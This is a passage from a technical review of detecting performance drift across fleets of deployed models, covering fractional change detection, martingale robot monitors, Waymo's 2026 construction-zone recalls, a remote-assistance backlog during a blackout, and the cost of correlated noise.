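Two further steps shorten the list. Set reduction removes snow in New York, because the higher-ranked cause, snow, already covers it. Counterfactual analysis then changes the flags on all snow images to "no" and recalculates the other candidates to check what snow doesn't explain. New York now has one flag in three images, below the 51% limit, so it drops out. Phone B drops out for the same reason, and only snow remains.

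Hao and colleagues tested this on a simulated fleet with 16 phones in each of seven locations. Each phone took two animal photos a day on average, and historical weather records determined which photos got artificial rain, snow or fog. Over 14 days, one phone contributed about 28 photos and the fleet about 3,100. The full procedure grouped the photos perfectly in seven of eight tests with different combinations of weather effects, and made some mistakes in the test where snow was the only cause. Itemset mining alone grouped the photos perfectly in two of the eight tests.

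### Adapting to the right cause

After finding a cause, Nazar makes a version of the model for it. The phones upload 1% of their images by default, and the server uses those that match the cause to adjust the model. The images have no labels, so the usual method, TENT, trains the model to make more confident predictions on them. TENT changes only the normalization layers, which take up 0.4 megabytes in a 92-megabyte model. A phone can therefore store several versions and pick the one that fits the current conditions.

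Hao and colleagues divided images into 17 groups, one for each of the 16 distortions and one for clean images. Adapting a separate version of the model to each group gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 42.4% for a single version adapted to all the images and 38.7% for the original model. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of the causes, so accuracy may be lower than 61.5% when Nazar has to diagnose them itself.

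A wrong diagnosis greatly reduces accuracy. The version adapted to fog correctly classified 66.7% of foggy images but only 16.4% of images with other distortions. On clean images it scored 26.8%, compared with 74.6% for a version adapted to clean images.

When the complete system had to find the causes itself, its average accuracy was also higher than that of one model adapted to everything, by 10.1% to 19.4% depending on model size. This test used 27,604 images of traffic-related objects, taken from cars in European cities, with artificial weather that followed the records for January to April 2020. A full cycle took 49.5 minutes, including 46 seconds to find the cause.

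Nazar lost this advantage in a test on animal photos where a few species dominated at each location. Under moderately severe weather effects, it did no better than adapting to everything, because each version was trained on images with too little variety. Adapting half as often gave each version more varied images and restored a lead of 0.9%.

### A cause that nobody logged

Hao and colleagues name an incomplete log as the main limitation of their method, Nazar. If one manufacturer's lenses distort images but the log doesn't record the manufacturer, the researchers expect Nazar to group the affected phones by something the log does record, such as phone model, location or device ID, and to adapt to that group. The operator's staff would then have to find the real cause.

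This works if all the bad lenses are in one phone model, but it could easily fail if they are spread over many. Suppose 10% of phones have a bad lens, and the model flags 80% of their images and 20% of images from other phones. If the bad lenses are spread evenly, every phone model and every location has a flag rate of 26%, far below the 51% limit. Only the device IDs would separate the affected phones from the rest. But in a fleet of more than 100 equally active phones, each phone supplies less than 1% of the log, so the default settings exclude every device ID. The operator could lower the 1% minimum, but that would produce more chance findings.

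The fixed limits also make Nazar a weak detector of change. If drift raises a group's flag rate from 20% to 40%, the group never qualifies, however many images confirm the rise. A location where the model has always had low confidence can qualify even if nothing there has changed, because Nazar compares groups with one another rather than with their own past. This is acceptable for deciding where to improve a model, but not for determining when its performance began to decline.

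The flags are also poor evidence that an adaptation has worked. After adaptation, the system flagged distorted images no more often than clean ones, and Hao and colleagues conclude that it will not keep reporting causes it has already adapted to. But TENT trains the model to be more certain, and the flag measures only certainty. The flag rate would therefore fall even if accuracy did not recover, so someone has to check the model's answers to find out whether it did.

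### When enough units have declined

Beytur's dissertation, *Offloading and Managing Change in Cloud-Assisted Machine Learning Systems* (2026), studies how to use a small number of checked answers. Each unit runs a small model and can send difficult tasks to a more accurate model on a server. The server can also check the small model by repeating one of its tasks and treating a different answer as an error. This assumes that the large model is still reliable on the new data. Checks use bandwidth and computing time, so the server makes only one at a time for the whole fleet. The operator has to decide which unit to check next and when to raise an alarm.

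Earlier detectors that could sample only some streams at a time looked for the first change in any stream. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) presents one that samples almost at random before a change, then concentrates on the affected streams. A simpler, greedy rule stays with one stream until the evidence of a change there reaches zero or the alarm threshold. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) describes a method that detected changes faster than the greedy rule in simulations.

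Updating a whole fleet is expensive and may interrupt service, so Beytur defines fractional change detection, where an alarm should sound only when the fraction of affected units, ρ, exceeds a target ρ* (the null hypothesis is ρ ≤ ρ*). Units may decline at different times, but Beytur assumes that each affected unit loses the same amount of accuracy, Δ, and that the operator knows each unit's accuracy before the change.

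**Greedy Partial Sum-CUSUM** keeps a separate CUSUM for each unit. Suppose that 1,000 units are each right 90% of the time, that affected units fall to 80%, and that the target fraction is 10%, so the operator tolerates 100 affected units. A wrong answer adds 0.693 to a unit's CUSUM, and a right answer subtracts 0.118. The detector leaves out the 100 largest sums, to allow for the tolerated units, and raises an alarm when the total of the rest reaches a threshold h.

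The total amounts to a likelihood ratio between the best explanation of the data with more than 100 affected units and the best with at most 100. The first uses all the sums, because none is negative. The second uses only the 100 largest, so the difference between the two is the sum of the others.

The server always checks the unit with the 101st-largest sum, because more evidence about the top 100 would not directly bring the alarm closer. If that unit's sum grows enough, the unit moves into the top 100 and another becomes the 101st. If the sum returns to zero, the unit goes to the back of the queue. All units ranked below the 101st therefore have a sum of zero, so the total equals the 101st-largest sum. An alarm means that 101 units each have strong evidence against them, and the operator gets a list of them.

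**Adaptive Global-CUSUM** keeps a single sum for the fleet and checks units at random. In the same example, a random check finds an error 11% of the time if 10% of the units are affected, 12% if 20% are, and 15% if half are. The detector adds to the sum the log-likelihood ratio between the estimated affected fraction and the target fraction, resetting at zero as usual. It estimates the affected fraction by dividing the average loss of accuracy since the last reset by Δ. If accuracy has been 87.5% instead of 90%, the estimate is 0.025/0.1, or 25%. The detector does not identify which units are affected.

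### Track individuals or pool them

Beytur proves that with a threshold of h, both detectors have an average run length of at least e^h checks, even if the affected fraction is exactly at the target. For a run length of γ, the threshold is therefore log γ. When false alarms are rare and the units have the same accuracy p, the detection delays are approximately

Nρ* · log γ · 2p(1 − p)/Δ² for tracking individuals, and

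log γ · 2p(1 − p)/[(ρ − ρ*)²Δ²] for pooling,

where N is the number of units. The pooling formula assumes a detector that knows the true affected fraction. Tracking individuals takes longer in a larger fleet, since more units have to be identified. Pooling takes the same number of checks in any fleet, but many more if the affected fraction is close to the target. Dividing one formula by the other gives a simple rule: tracking individuals is faster when

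Nρ* < 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

The two formulas share a factor that is about 207 for an accuracy of 0.9, a drop of 0.1 and a run length of 10⁵ checks. The table gives the approximate delay, in checks, for a target fraction of 10%.

| Units in the fleet | Tracking individuals | Pooling, 20% affected | Pooling, 50% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,040 | 20,700 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 2,070 | 20,700 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 20,700 | 20,700 | 1,300 |
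| 10,000 | 207,000 | 20,700 | 1,300 |

In a fleet of 1,000 units, the two methods are equally fast if 20% of the units are affected. An operator who can pay for 200 checks a day and accepts a false alarm about every 500 days would wait 104 days to detect the shift with either method. If half the fleet is affected, pooling takes under a week.

Smaller declines are much harder to detect. When robots' failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the shared factor is about 4,500 instead of 207, and pooling takes about 28,000 checks even with half the fleet affected. At 200 checks a day, that is 141 days.

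### Where the simulations depart from the rule

Beytur simulated 50 units with accuracies between 85% and 95%, a drop of 0.1 and a target ρ* of 10%. With 20% of the units affected, tracking individuals was faster, as the rule predicts. With half affected, the rule still slightly favors tracking individuals, because Nρ* (5) is less than 1/(ρ − ρ*)² (6.25), but pooling was faster in the simulation.

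The approximations explain most of this. The formula counts five units, but the alarm requires evidence against six. With six units and the exact Kullback-Leibler divergences, the totals are nearly equal, at about 1,560 checks for tracking individuals and about 1,550 for pooling. The formula also leaves out the checks that tracking individuals uses on healthy units while searching for affected ones.

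Beytur's theorem does include the search, but only through a very loose bound. For 1,000 units, 101 of them affected, the part of the bound that covers healthy units is nearly 3 million checks. This part grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, while the simulated delays grew only about in proportion to fleet size. The pooled detectors' delay hardly depended on the number of units, as the theory predicts.

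The pooled detector also has to estimate the fraction of units affected, which slows it down. After 1,300 checks, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.1. That matters little if the true fraction is 0.5 and the target is 0.1, but it is as large as the gap between a true fraction of 0.2 and the same target. In the simulations, the detector was therefore much slower than an oracle given the true fraction when 20% of the units were affected, and much closer to the oracle's speed when half were.

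Another test simulated 100 routers that looked for network attacks. Their model, trained on 2017 traffic, was right 99.93% of the time. Some routers also received 2018 traffic, which lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The fraction of routers affected jumped to 50% at one moment. The rule favors pooling here because Nρ* is 10 and the other side is again only 6.25.

When 10% of the routers were affected before the jump, the fastest method was a version of the greedy rule. It checks one router at a time until that router's sum either resets to zero or reaches the threshold, and it raises an alarm after 11 routers have reached the threshold. Before the jump, it had already gathered evidence that the first ten routers were affected, so it had few left to find. The formulas don't account for this earlier evidence. The pooled detectors also needed higher thresholds, because false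 alarms are hardest to avoid when the fleet is exactly at the target.

A pooled detector was the worst affected. It avoids estimating the fraction and measures only whether the data suggest a value above or below the target. When the fraction is at the target, the detector's sum has no tendency to fall, so its average run length grows only with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially.

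Beytur also simulated 100 cameras whose lenses gradually got dirty. Blur lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 93.9% to as little as 57%, and each camera got worse at its own pace. All the detectors took longer to respond than they did to a sudden change. When dirt eventually affected 50% of the cameras instead of 15%, the pooled detectors became faster, but those tracking individual cameras became slower and less predictable. Because dirt spread to so many cameras, the fleet passed the 10% target when most of the affected cameras had barely declined, so their individual sums grew slowly.

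### What a pooled error rate leaves open

The pooled detector infers the affected fraction from the fleet's average accuracy, so it can't distinguish a large decline in a few units from a small decline in many. Ten routers that each lose 30 percentage points lower the average by the same amount as 30 routers that each lose ten. This may have added to the pooled detectors' difficulties in the router test, where the real losses were about three times the assumed drop.

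The method also depends heavily on knowing the fleet's original accuracy. If the true average was 89% and the operator believes it was 90%, the error looks the same as another 10% of the fleet being affected. Tracking units individually is less sensitive to this error, because the sum for a healthy unit that is right 89% of the time still falls on average and so keeps returning to zero.

An operator could use some checks to sample the fleet at random and the rest to follow up suspicious units. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* divides its budget in a similar way among regions of the input data. It uses part of the budget on inputs similar to those with large past errors, chosen with a probability proportional to the squared error. It uses the rest on regions picked at random, and is more likely to accept a region the longer it has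 gone unchecked. In a fleet, the operator would use the random checks to estimate how far a problem has spread and the follow-up checks to find which units have it.

An operator shouldn't always retrain immediately, even when an alarm is correct. Beytur models drift as a series of states that each last for a random time, and finds that the best time to retrain depends on how these durations are distributed. If a state that has already lasted a long time is likely to last even longer, waiting can be better, because many new states will end quickly. For example, snow that lasts all winter could justify a new model for every phone, even if a week of snow might not.

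## Robots and robotaxi fleets, 2021 to 2026

A robot can do damage long before its operator has enough data to raise a fleet-wide alarm, so researchers have built monitors that a single robot can run on its own data. These monitors work well when the change is large but are of little use for rare faults, such as the one behind Waymo's June 2026 recall. Before that recall, 3,871 robotaxis had driven into construction zones only 13 times in total.

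### A few failed grasps

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up 500 different mugs. They used PAC-Bayes, a method from learning theory that produces a guarantee along with the policy. The guarantee here was that the arm would fail on at most 10% of mugs from the same source, with 99% confidence.

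The monitor checks whether the robot's failure rate has risen above its guaranteed limit of 10%. If the failure rate in n new attempts exceeds that limit by τ, the probability of a result at least that bad from a robot still within the limit is at most exp(−2nτ²). With three failures in three attempts, τ is 0.9 and the probability is at most 0.8%. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the monitor raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. It also raised an alarm when they spread the mugs over a wider area than in training.

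The monitor uses only outcomes, so harmless changes should not trigger it. In simulated drone flights, changes that made no difference to the task triggered two standard detectors based on a neural network's output scores, but not this monitor. It can also confirm that a robot is doing no worse than in training, and it returns "unknown" when the data don't show whether performance has worsened. One version lets the operator cap the rates of both false alarms and false reassurance.

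The guarantee is too loose for small changes. A robot whose failure rate rises from 2% to 3% stays under a 10% failure limit. Even with a 2% limit, the formula would require about 15,000 attempts at the usual 5% significance level, or about two years of work at 20 tasks a day. The false-alarm limit also applies only to a single test on a set number of attempts, so a robot that repeats the test after every grasp has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

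### Betting on which image is newer

A martingale solves the problem of repeated testing. It is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. A monitor can therefore start with an imaginary $1, place bets that are fair only if nothing has changed, and raise an alarm if its total reaches $100. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

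Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a game from camera images. After each episode, such as one trip along a runway, the monitor takes one new image and pairs it with a random old one. A small neural network then guesses which is newer. If the images still come from the same distribution, no network can be right more than half the time, so the bet is fair. After n guesses, of which Sₙ were correct, the winnings are

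Mₙ = exp(Sₙ) / [(1 + e)/2]ⁿ.

Each correct guess multiplies the winnings by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, which makes the game fair. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses. Mₙ is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that steers by camera along a runway as day turns into night. The monitor detected the change in all 100 trials, after 14.5 episodes on average. An earlier martingale method took 161 episodes and missed the change in 34 trials. Part of the gap arose because the earlier method handled raw images poorly. When the researchers gave it features from a trained neural network, it took 37 episodes and missed one change. In 300 trials without a change, the new monitor raised two false alarms, within its 1% limit.

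Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a free-flyer, a robot that floats on a granite table to imitate a spacecraft. The robot had to steer toward a docking target. After each attempt, the researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The alarm came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. An outcome-based monitor could not have detected the problem before that failure. The researchers compare this gradual change to a bolt that works loose without any effect until it falls out.

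These delays are close to a best case. Because the bet size is fixed, the winnings tend to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A faint change that lets the network guess correctly 60% of the time would probably never raise an alarm. A smaller bet, tuned to 60% accuracy, would take about 230 episodes to raise one.

The monitor also lacks CUSUM's reset at zero. In the day-to-night test the change began with the first new episode, but a working robot may have a long quiet period first, and the winnings shrink during it. After 100 quiet episodes, the network typically needs about 44 correct guesses in a row to reach the threshold, instead of 13. Adding a reset would give up the limit on the chance of a false alarm over the robot's whole life, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one.

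### Replace the camera or retrain the model

An alarm about the images doesn't identify what needs repair, so Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, ran several of these monitors at once, each on a different stage of the robot's processing. On the simulated aircraft, one monitor checked the camera images and another the model's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading relative to the center of the runway. A failing camera makes the images grainy but at first should not change the distribution of those estimates, whereas a new airport with a wider runway changes both the images and the estimates. The monitor that reaches its threshold first suggests the cause.

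The monitors took 15 episodes on average to detect a failing camera and 22 to detect a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier martingale method. Hindy and colleagues then measured how much a correct diagnosis helps. The table gives the model's mean squared error after each response. Before the change, the error was 0.17.

| Change | No response | Retraining on all data equally | Wrong fix | Right fix |
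|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right fix is to replace the camera if it caused the shift, or to retrain the model with more weight on recent images if the new airport did. Replacing the camera would do almost nothing to correct a shift caused by the airport.

In a longer simulation, changes occurred at random, on average once every 100 episodes. The monitored aircraft never crashed in 1,000 episodes, while one that received every fix on a fixed schedule crashed 5.6 times on average. When serviced twice as often, the aircraft on the fixed schedule still crashed 3.8 times, because a change soon after one service could cause a crash before the next.

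The diagnosis is less certain when two causes affect the same data. A third monitor, designed to detect changes in brightness, responded first to such changes in 89% of trials, and the camera monitor responded first in the rest. Using three monitors can also raise the probability of a false alarm to as much as 3%. Hindy and colleagues leave the problem of combining correlated monitors to future work. On the free-flyer, their method again detected both kinds of change faster than the earlier method, with no false alarms.

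### From one robot's monitor to the fleet's

These monitors are suited to keeping a single robot safe. Each one compares a robot only with its own past, so a mix shift elsewhere in the fleet can't affect it, and an alarm identifies the robot to take out of service. They are too slow to stop a robot mid-task, and Luo and colleagues intend them for decisions between tasks.

Running one on every robot also produces few false alarms. If each of 500 robots has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator can expect at most five over the life of the fleet. The daily tests described earlier, with a 0.1% false-alarm probability, would produce five in ten days. But if 20 cameras fail, the alarms don't show whether the failures have a common cause.

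Luo and colleagues suggest that a fleet could share one monitor, with each robot counting as a separate episode. A fleet that completes 10,000 tasks a day would supply 14 episodes in two minutes. They did not test this, and the fixed bet would work poorly when only some robots have changed. Suppose that the network always recognizes an image from a changed robot and has to guess for the rest. If 5% of the robots have changed, it is right 52.5% of the time, far below the 62% at which the winnings tend to grow. At least 24% of the fleet would have to change to reach that level. The robots' images would also have to be independent, and they are not if one storm darkens all of them.

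Little published work from 2025 and 2026 pools signals of this kind across physical robots. Recent fleet studies such as *Learning from Fleet Experience* and *ARMADA* pool task outcomes and human interventions, mainly to improve the policy. Beytur built detectors that estimate how much of a fleet has declined, but tested them on simulated routers and cameras.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

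The best public record of a fleet-wide fault in robots comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo had to describe the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The timeline below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

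| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| April 19 | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings and restricts freeway driving until the cars handle closures better |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
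| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until Waymo has found and addressed the causes |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo begins to update the software |
| June 25 | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| June 29 | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |

The recall covered 3,871 cars, or about 300 for each time a car drove into a construction zone. These entries took place within 38 days, so at that rate a single car would make one about every 31 years. A monitor that compares a car with its own past could not have found the fault in time.

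Waymo also did not need a statistical test to find the fault, because the acceptable number of entries is close to zero and a recording of one entry can show what went wrong. The cars ran similar software, so they all had the same fault, and the report accordingly estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The fleet mattered because it encountered enough closures for a rare error to occur. Deciding what the events had in common took time. The committee first met nine days after the first entry, and one day after the five entries on April 19. In May, it restricted freeway driving the day after the seven new entries.

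The 13 entries are closer to three independent observations than to 13, because cars with the same software evidently failed together when they met similar conditions. If the entries had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days, a day with five or more would occur about once in 90 years, but two such days occurred.

It also combines two faults. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognize closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The April measures, meant to improve the response to freeway closures, did not prevent the May entries. The June update addressed both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving these zones more priority over other hazards, and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made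 it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

### Did the fix work?

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet, which had grown to 4,488 cars, for nearly the same problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes on Route 101 on November 5, so either there were two groups of three or one of the dates is wrong.

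A rough comparison can't show whether the June update had reduced the rate. If the rate per car per day had stayed the same, the larger fleet would have had about 16 incidents in those 40 days, but it had 11. Chance would produce a drop at least this large about a quarter of the time, and more often if incidents come in clusters. The spring period also begins and ends with an incident, which inflates its rate, and includes days when Waymo had restricted freeway driving, which lowers it. A better measure, which Waymo could compute but outsiders can't, would divide the incidents by the number of closures the cars encountered.

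California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways starting November 11 because the entries had continued despite corrective measures, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It had no final remedy when it filed the recall. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

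Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so the fix was incomplete. The rate of violations may still have fallen, since the period after the fix may have been longer and the fleet larger, but for an error that should never happen, the incomplete fix is the more important finding.

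A fleet operator sometimes needs little evidence to act. Waymo's other November recall followed a single collision, in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Seven thousand dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for a response stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

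The city's account puts more emphasis on the cars that stopped, and gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled vehicles. This is probably a count of stalls, in which one car can appear several times, rather than a count of different cars. NHTSA's later school bus investigation, which concerns a software update from late 2025, covers nearly 3,000 Waymo cars, and those were spread over several cities. If the figure does count stalls, the two accounts are compatible. There was then about one stall for every five crossings, if all the stalls happened at dark signals.

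An example with invented numbers shows how a backlog like this arises. Suppose that 800 cars share a group of remote operators and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On a normal day, each car makes one request every two hours. That is 400 requests an hour, which keep three to four operators busy on average. With ten operators on duty, only about one request in 400 would have to wait.

During a blackout, each moving car makes ten requests an hour. If all 800 kept moving, they would make 8,000 requests an hour and occupy 67 operators. Ten operators can answer only 1,200 an hour. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once enough cars are waiting. The table shows where it settles.

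| Operators | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 680 | 34 minutes |
| 20 | 240 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| 40 | 480 | 320 | 4 minutes |
| 67 | 735 | 65 | 32 seconds |

With ten operators, 85% of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment, although each stopped car needs only 30 seconds of help. Once the backlog levels off, the fleet produces 1,500 stalls in 75 minutes.

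Sharing operators saves money because cars normally need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. Faster detection would not have helped much, because a sudden rise in requests is about the easiest change a fleet can detect. In the invented example, operators receive about one request every ten seconds normally and 22 every ten seconds in the blackout. Operators can help more by answering the shared question once. If they know that the power is out in a district, they can tell every car there to treat the signals as four-way stops without asking. Waymo announced a similar change after the blackout, giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively.

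### Dividing supervisors among robots

In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque, Chen and colleagues studied which robots should get help first when there are more requests than people. It was an early paper on fleets of robots that share human supervisors and learn from their corrections. Their method re-ranks the robots at every time step. Robots that have violated a constraint, for example by getting stuck, come first, followed by those whose model is uncertain or likely to fail. The researchers judge a ranking by its return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance relative to the human help it used. In tests that included 100 simulated robots, their ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods.

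A later system, *Sirius-Fleet* (2024), predicts the outcome of a robot's next actions and requests help if it predicts a failure. It adjusts its criteria as the robots improve, to reduce the number of requests.

Neither approach would have prevented the backlog. A good ranking could have sent help first to cars that were blocking a fire engine, but ten operators would still have answered only 1,200 requests an hour. Fewer requests on normal days could even make the next backlog worse, because the company would have little reason to keep many operators on duty. The number of operators a fleet needs depends on how many robots may need help at once, which the average number of requests does not show.

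### What a regulator can pool

A regulator can combine evidence from companies that don't share data with one another. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under a 2025 amendment, companies must report serious crashes within five days and less serious ones in monthly reports. If five companies each have one crash with the same unusual cause, each may dismiss its own as bad luck, but the agency can see all five.

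The order covers only crashes, so a regulator relying on these reports would not have learned of the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026, which caused no collisions. The reports also omit the total distance each company's cars have driven, so the agency can't calculate a crash rate from them alone. Waymo's recalls covered 16% more cars in November 2026 than in June. Growth of that size would raise the company's crash count by about 16% with no change in how the cars drive, and expanding into a more difficult city would also cause a mix shift.

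Recall reports cover faults that have not caused a crash, but a company normally files one only after deciding that a defect exists. Other companies benefit mainly from the description of the fault. For example, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. A competitor can test its own cars for the same fault even if it has no flood data.

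## When units fail together

Most of the calculations so far assume that robots fail independently, but real robots share weather, software and suppliers. This causes two problems. The first is correlated noise, which is a problem for the monitor. If a storm makes every robot slightly worse for a day, the fleet's average moves and a pooled test raises a false alarm, although nothing lasting has changed. The second is correlated failure, which is a problem with the fleet itself. If a bad update makes every robot drop parcels, the alarm is correct, but the fault affects far more people than one broken robot could.

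### What a correlation of 0.01 costs

Let each robot's daily failure rate have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two robots. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. N robots have N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ², and averaging divides the total by N², so

Var(fleet average) = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

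For independent robots this would be σ²/N. The correlated fleet therefore provides only as much information as

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent robots, a number called the effective sample size. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, it is about 91. An operator who assumes independence and sets a 3-sigma alarm has really set it at 0.9 standard deviations. The table shows the effect on a daily test of 1,000 robots.

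| Correlation between robots | Effective sample size | Chance of a false alarm per day | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 38% | 2.6 |

Two robots' daily failure rates have a correlation of 0.01 if the fleet's underlying failure rate of 2% varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. This shared variation is almost impossible to notice in any one robot, because chance alone gives the daily failure rate of a robot with 20 tasks a day a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Averaging across the fleet cancels most of the chance variation but keeps the shared variation.

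CUSUM has the same weakness, because adding up log-likelihood ratios is only correct for independent observations. If a pooled CUSUM is designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, and its threshold is meant to allow one false alarm a year, a single day at 2.66% is enough to trigger it. With a correlation of 0.01, such a day comes about every six weeks.

A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the same variance into two parts:

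Var(fleet average) = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

If each robot's reading has variance σ² and every pair of readings has the same positive correlation r, the average over N robots has variance (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ². The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays the same, so the variance never falls below rσ². With a correlation of 0.01, even a million robots give a less precise average than 100 independent ones.

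If the failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, the rise takes an average of 9 days to reach three standard deviations with 1,000 independent robots. If the robots' failures have a correlation of 0.01, it takes 98 days, and an unlimited number of robots would shorten that only to 89. Collecting data for more days helps more than adding robots, as long as the conditions the robots share change from day to day; a month of bad weather may provide little more information than one day of it.

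### Measuring the shared noise or subtracting it

The simplest remedy is to measure how much the fleet's average varies from day to day, instead of calculating that variation from the number of tasks. This restores the intended false-alarm rate, but detection is still as slow as with 91 robots.

If robots at the same site share conditions but the sites are independent, the operator can use a clustered variance estimate. This treats each site's average as a single observation and measures the spread between sites. It needs a fair number of sites to estimate that spread well. A 3-sigma alarm based on this estimate would sound by chance in 0.4% of tests with 20 similar sites, and in 2% with five. The estimate also misses anything that affects all sites at once, such as a failure of the operator's servers.

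Another remedy is to subtract the day's fleet average from each robot's result, so that the effect of a storm that hits every robot cancels out. This works well for finding a few bad robots. If 5% of the fleet gets worse by one percentage point, the fleet average worsens by only 0.05 points, and the bad robots still stand out by 0.95 points. But if an update makes every robot worse by one point, the subtraction removes the whole change and the monitor shows no change.

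It is safer to subtract only the effects of causes that the operator has recorded, such as snow or holiday volumes, as Liu and colleagues suggested for sensors. This can still hide a fault that coincides with a recorded cause. If a faulty update goes out on the first snowy day of winter, a model trained on little data from snowy days may subtract the update's effects along with the snow's.

### Control groups and staged rollouts

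To test whether a new software version is worse, an operator can leave some randomly chosen robots on the old one. Both groups work through the same storms, so comparing their results cancels the shared noise, provided it affects both versions equally. Unlike subtracting the fleet average, comparing the groups preserves the effect of the update.

The control group has to be fairly large. With 500 of the 1,000 robots on the old version, a difference of 0.1 percentage points reaches three standard deviations after about 35 days. With only 50, it takes 186 days, longer than the 98 days it takes when comparing the whole fleet with its own past. The two methods take the same time with about 100 control robots. A control group also still works when shared conditions last for weeks.

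Comparing updated robots with a control group only detects harm from the new version. If customers switch to slippery packaging, both groups get worse together and the difference stays at zero, so the operator still has to compare the fleet with its past performance. The groups can also affect each other. If robots with the new version ask for help more often, they lengthen the queue for everyone, as in the San Francisco blackout, and the control group's performance falls too. And when an update fixes a safety problem, the control group has to work without the fix.

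A staged rollout provides a control group without a separate experiment. The operator sends the new version to perhaps 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then all of it, and compares the updated robots with the rest before each expansion. This also limits how many robots a bad update can reach. The operator should choose the robots for each stage at random, because otherwise a difference between sites can look like an effect of the update.

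Small rollout stages are unlikely to reveal rare faults. At the rate Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in spring 2026, a first stage with 1% of the fleet would have had one such entry about every 292 days. A rollout that ends in autumn may also miss a fault that appears only in winter, because by then no units are running the old version for comparison.

### Why an average of e-values survives dependence

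In some fleets, each robot tests itself and sends only a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The usual way to combine k p-values is Fisher's method, which computes

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This distribution is correct only if the p-values are independent.

Suppose ten robots work through the same storm, and it affects them so similarly that each gets a p-value of 0.1. A day this bad comes once in ten days, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0008, as if such a day came once in about 1,260 days.

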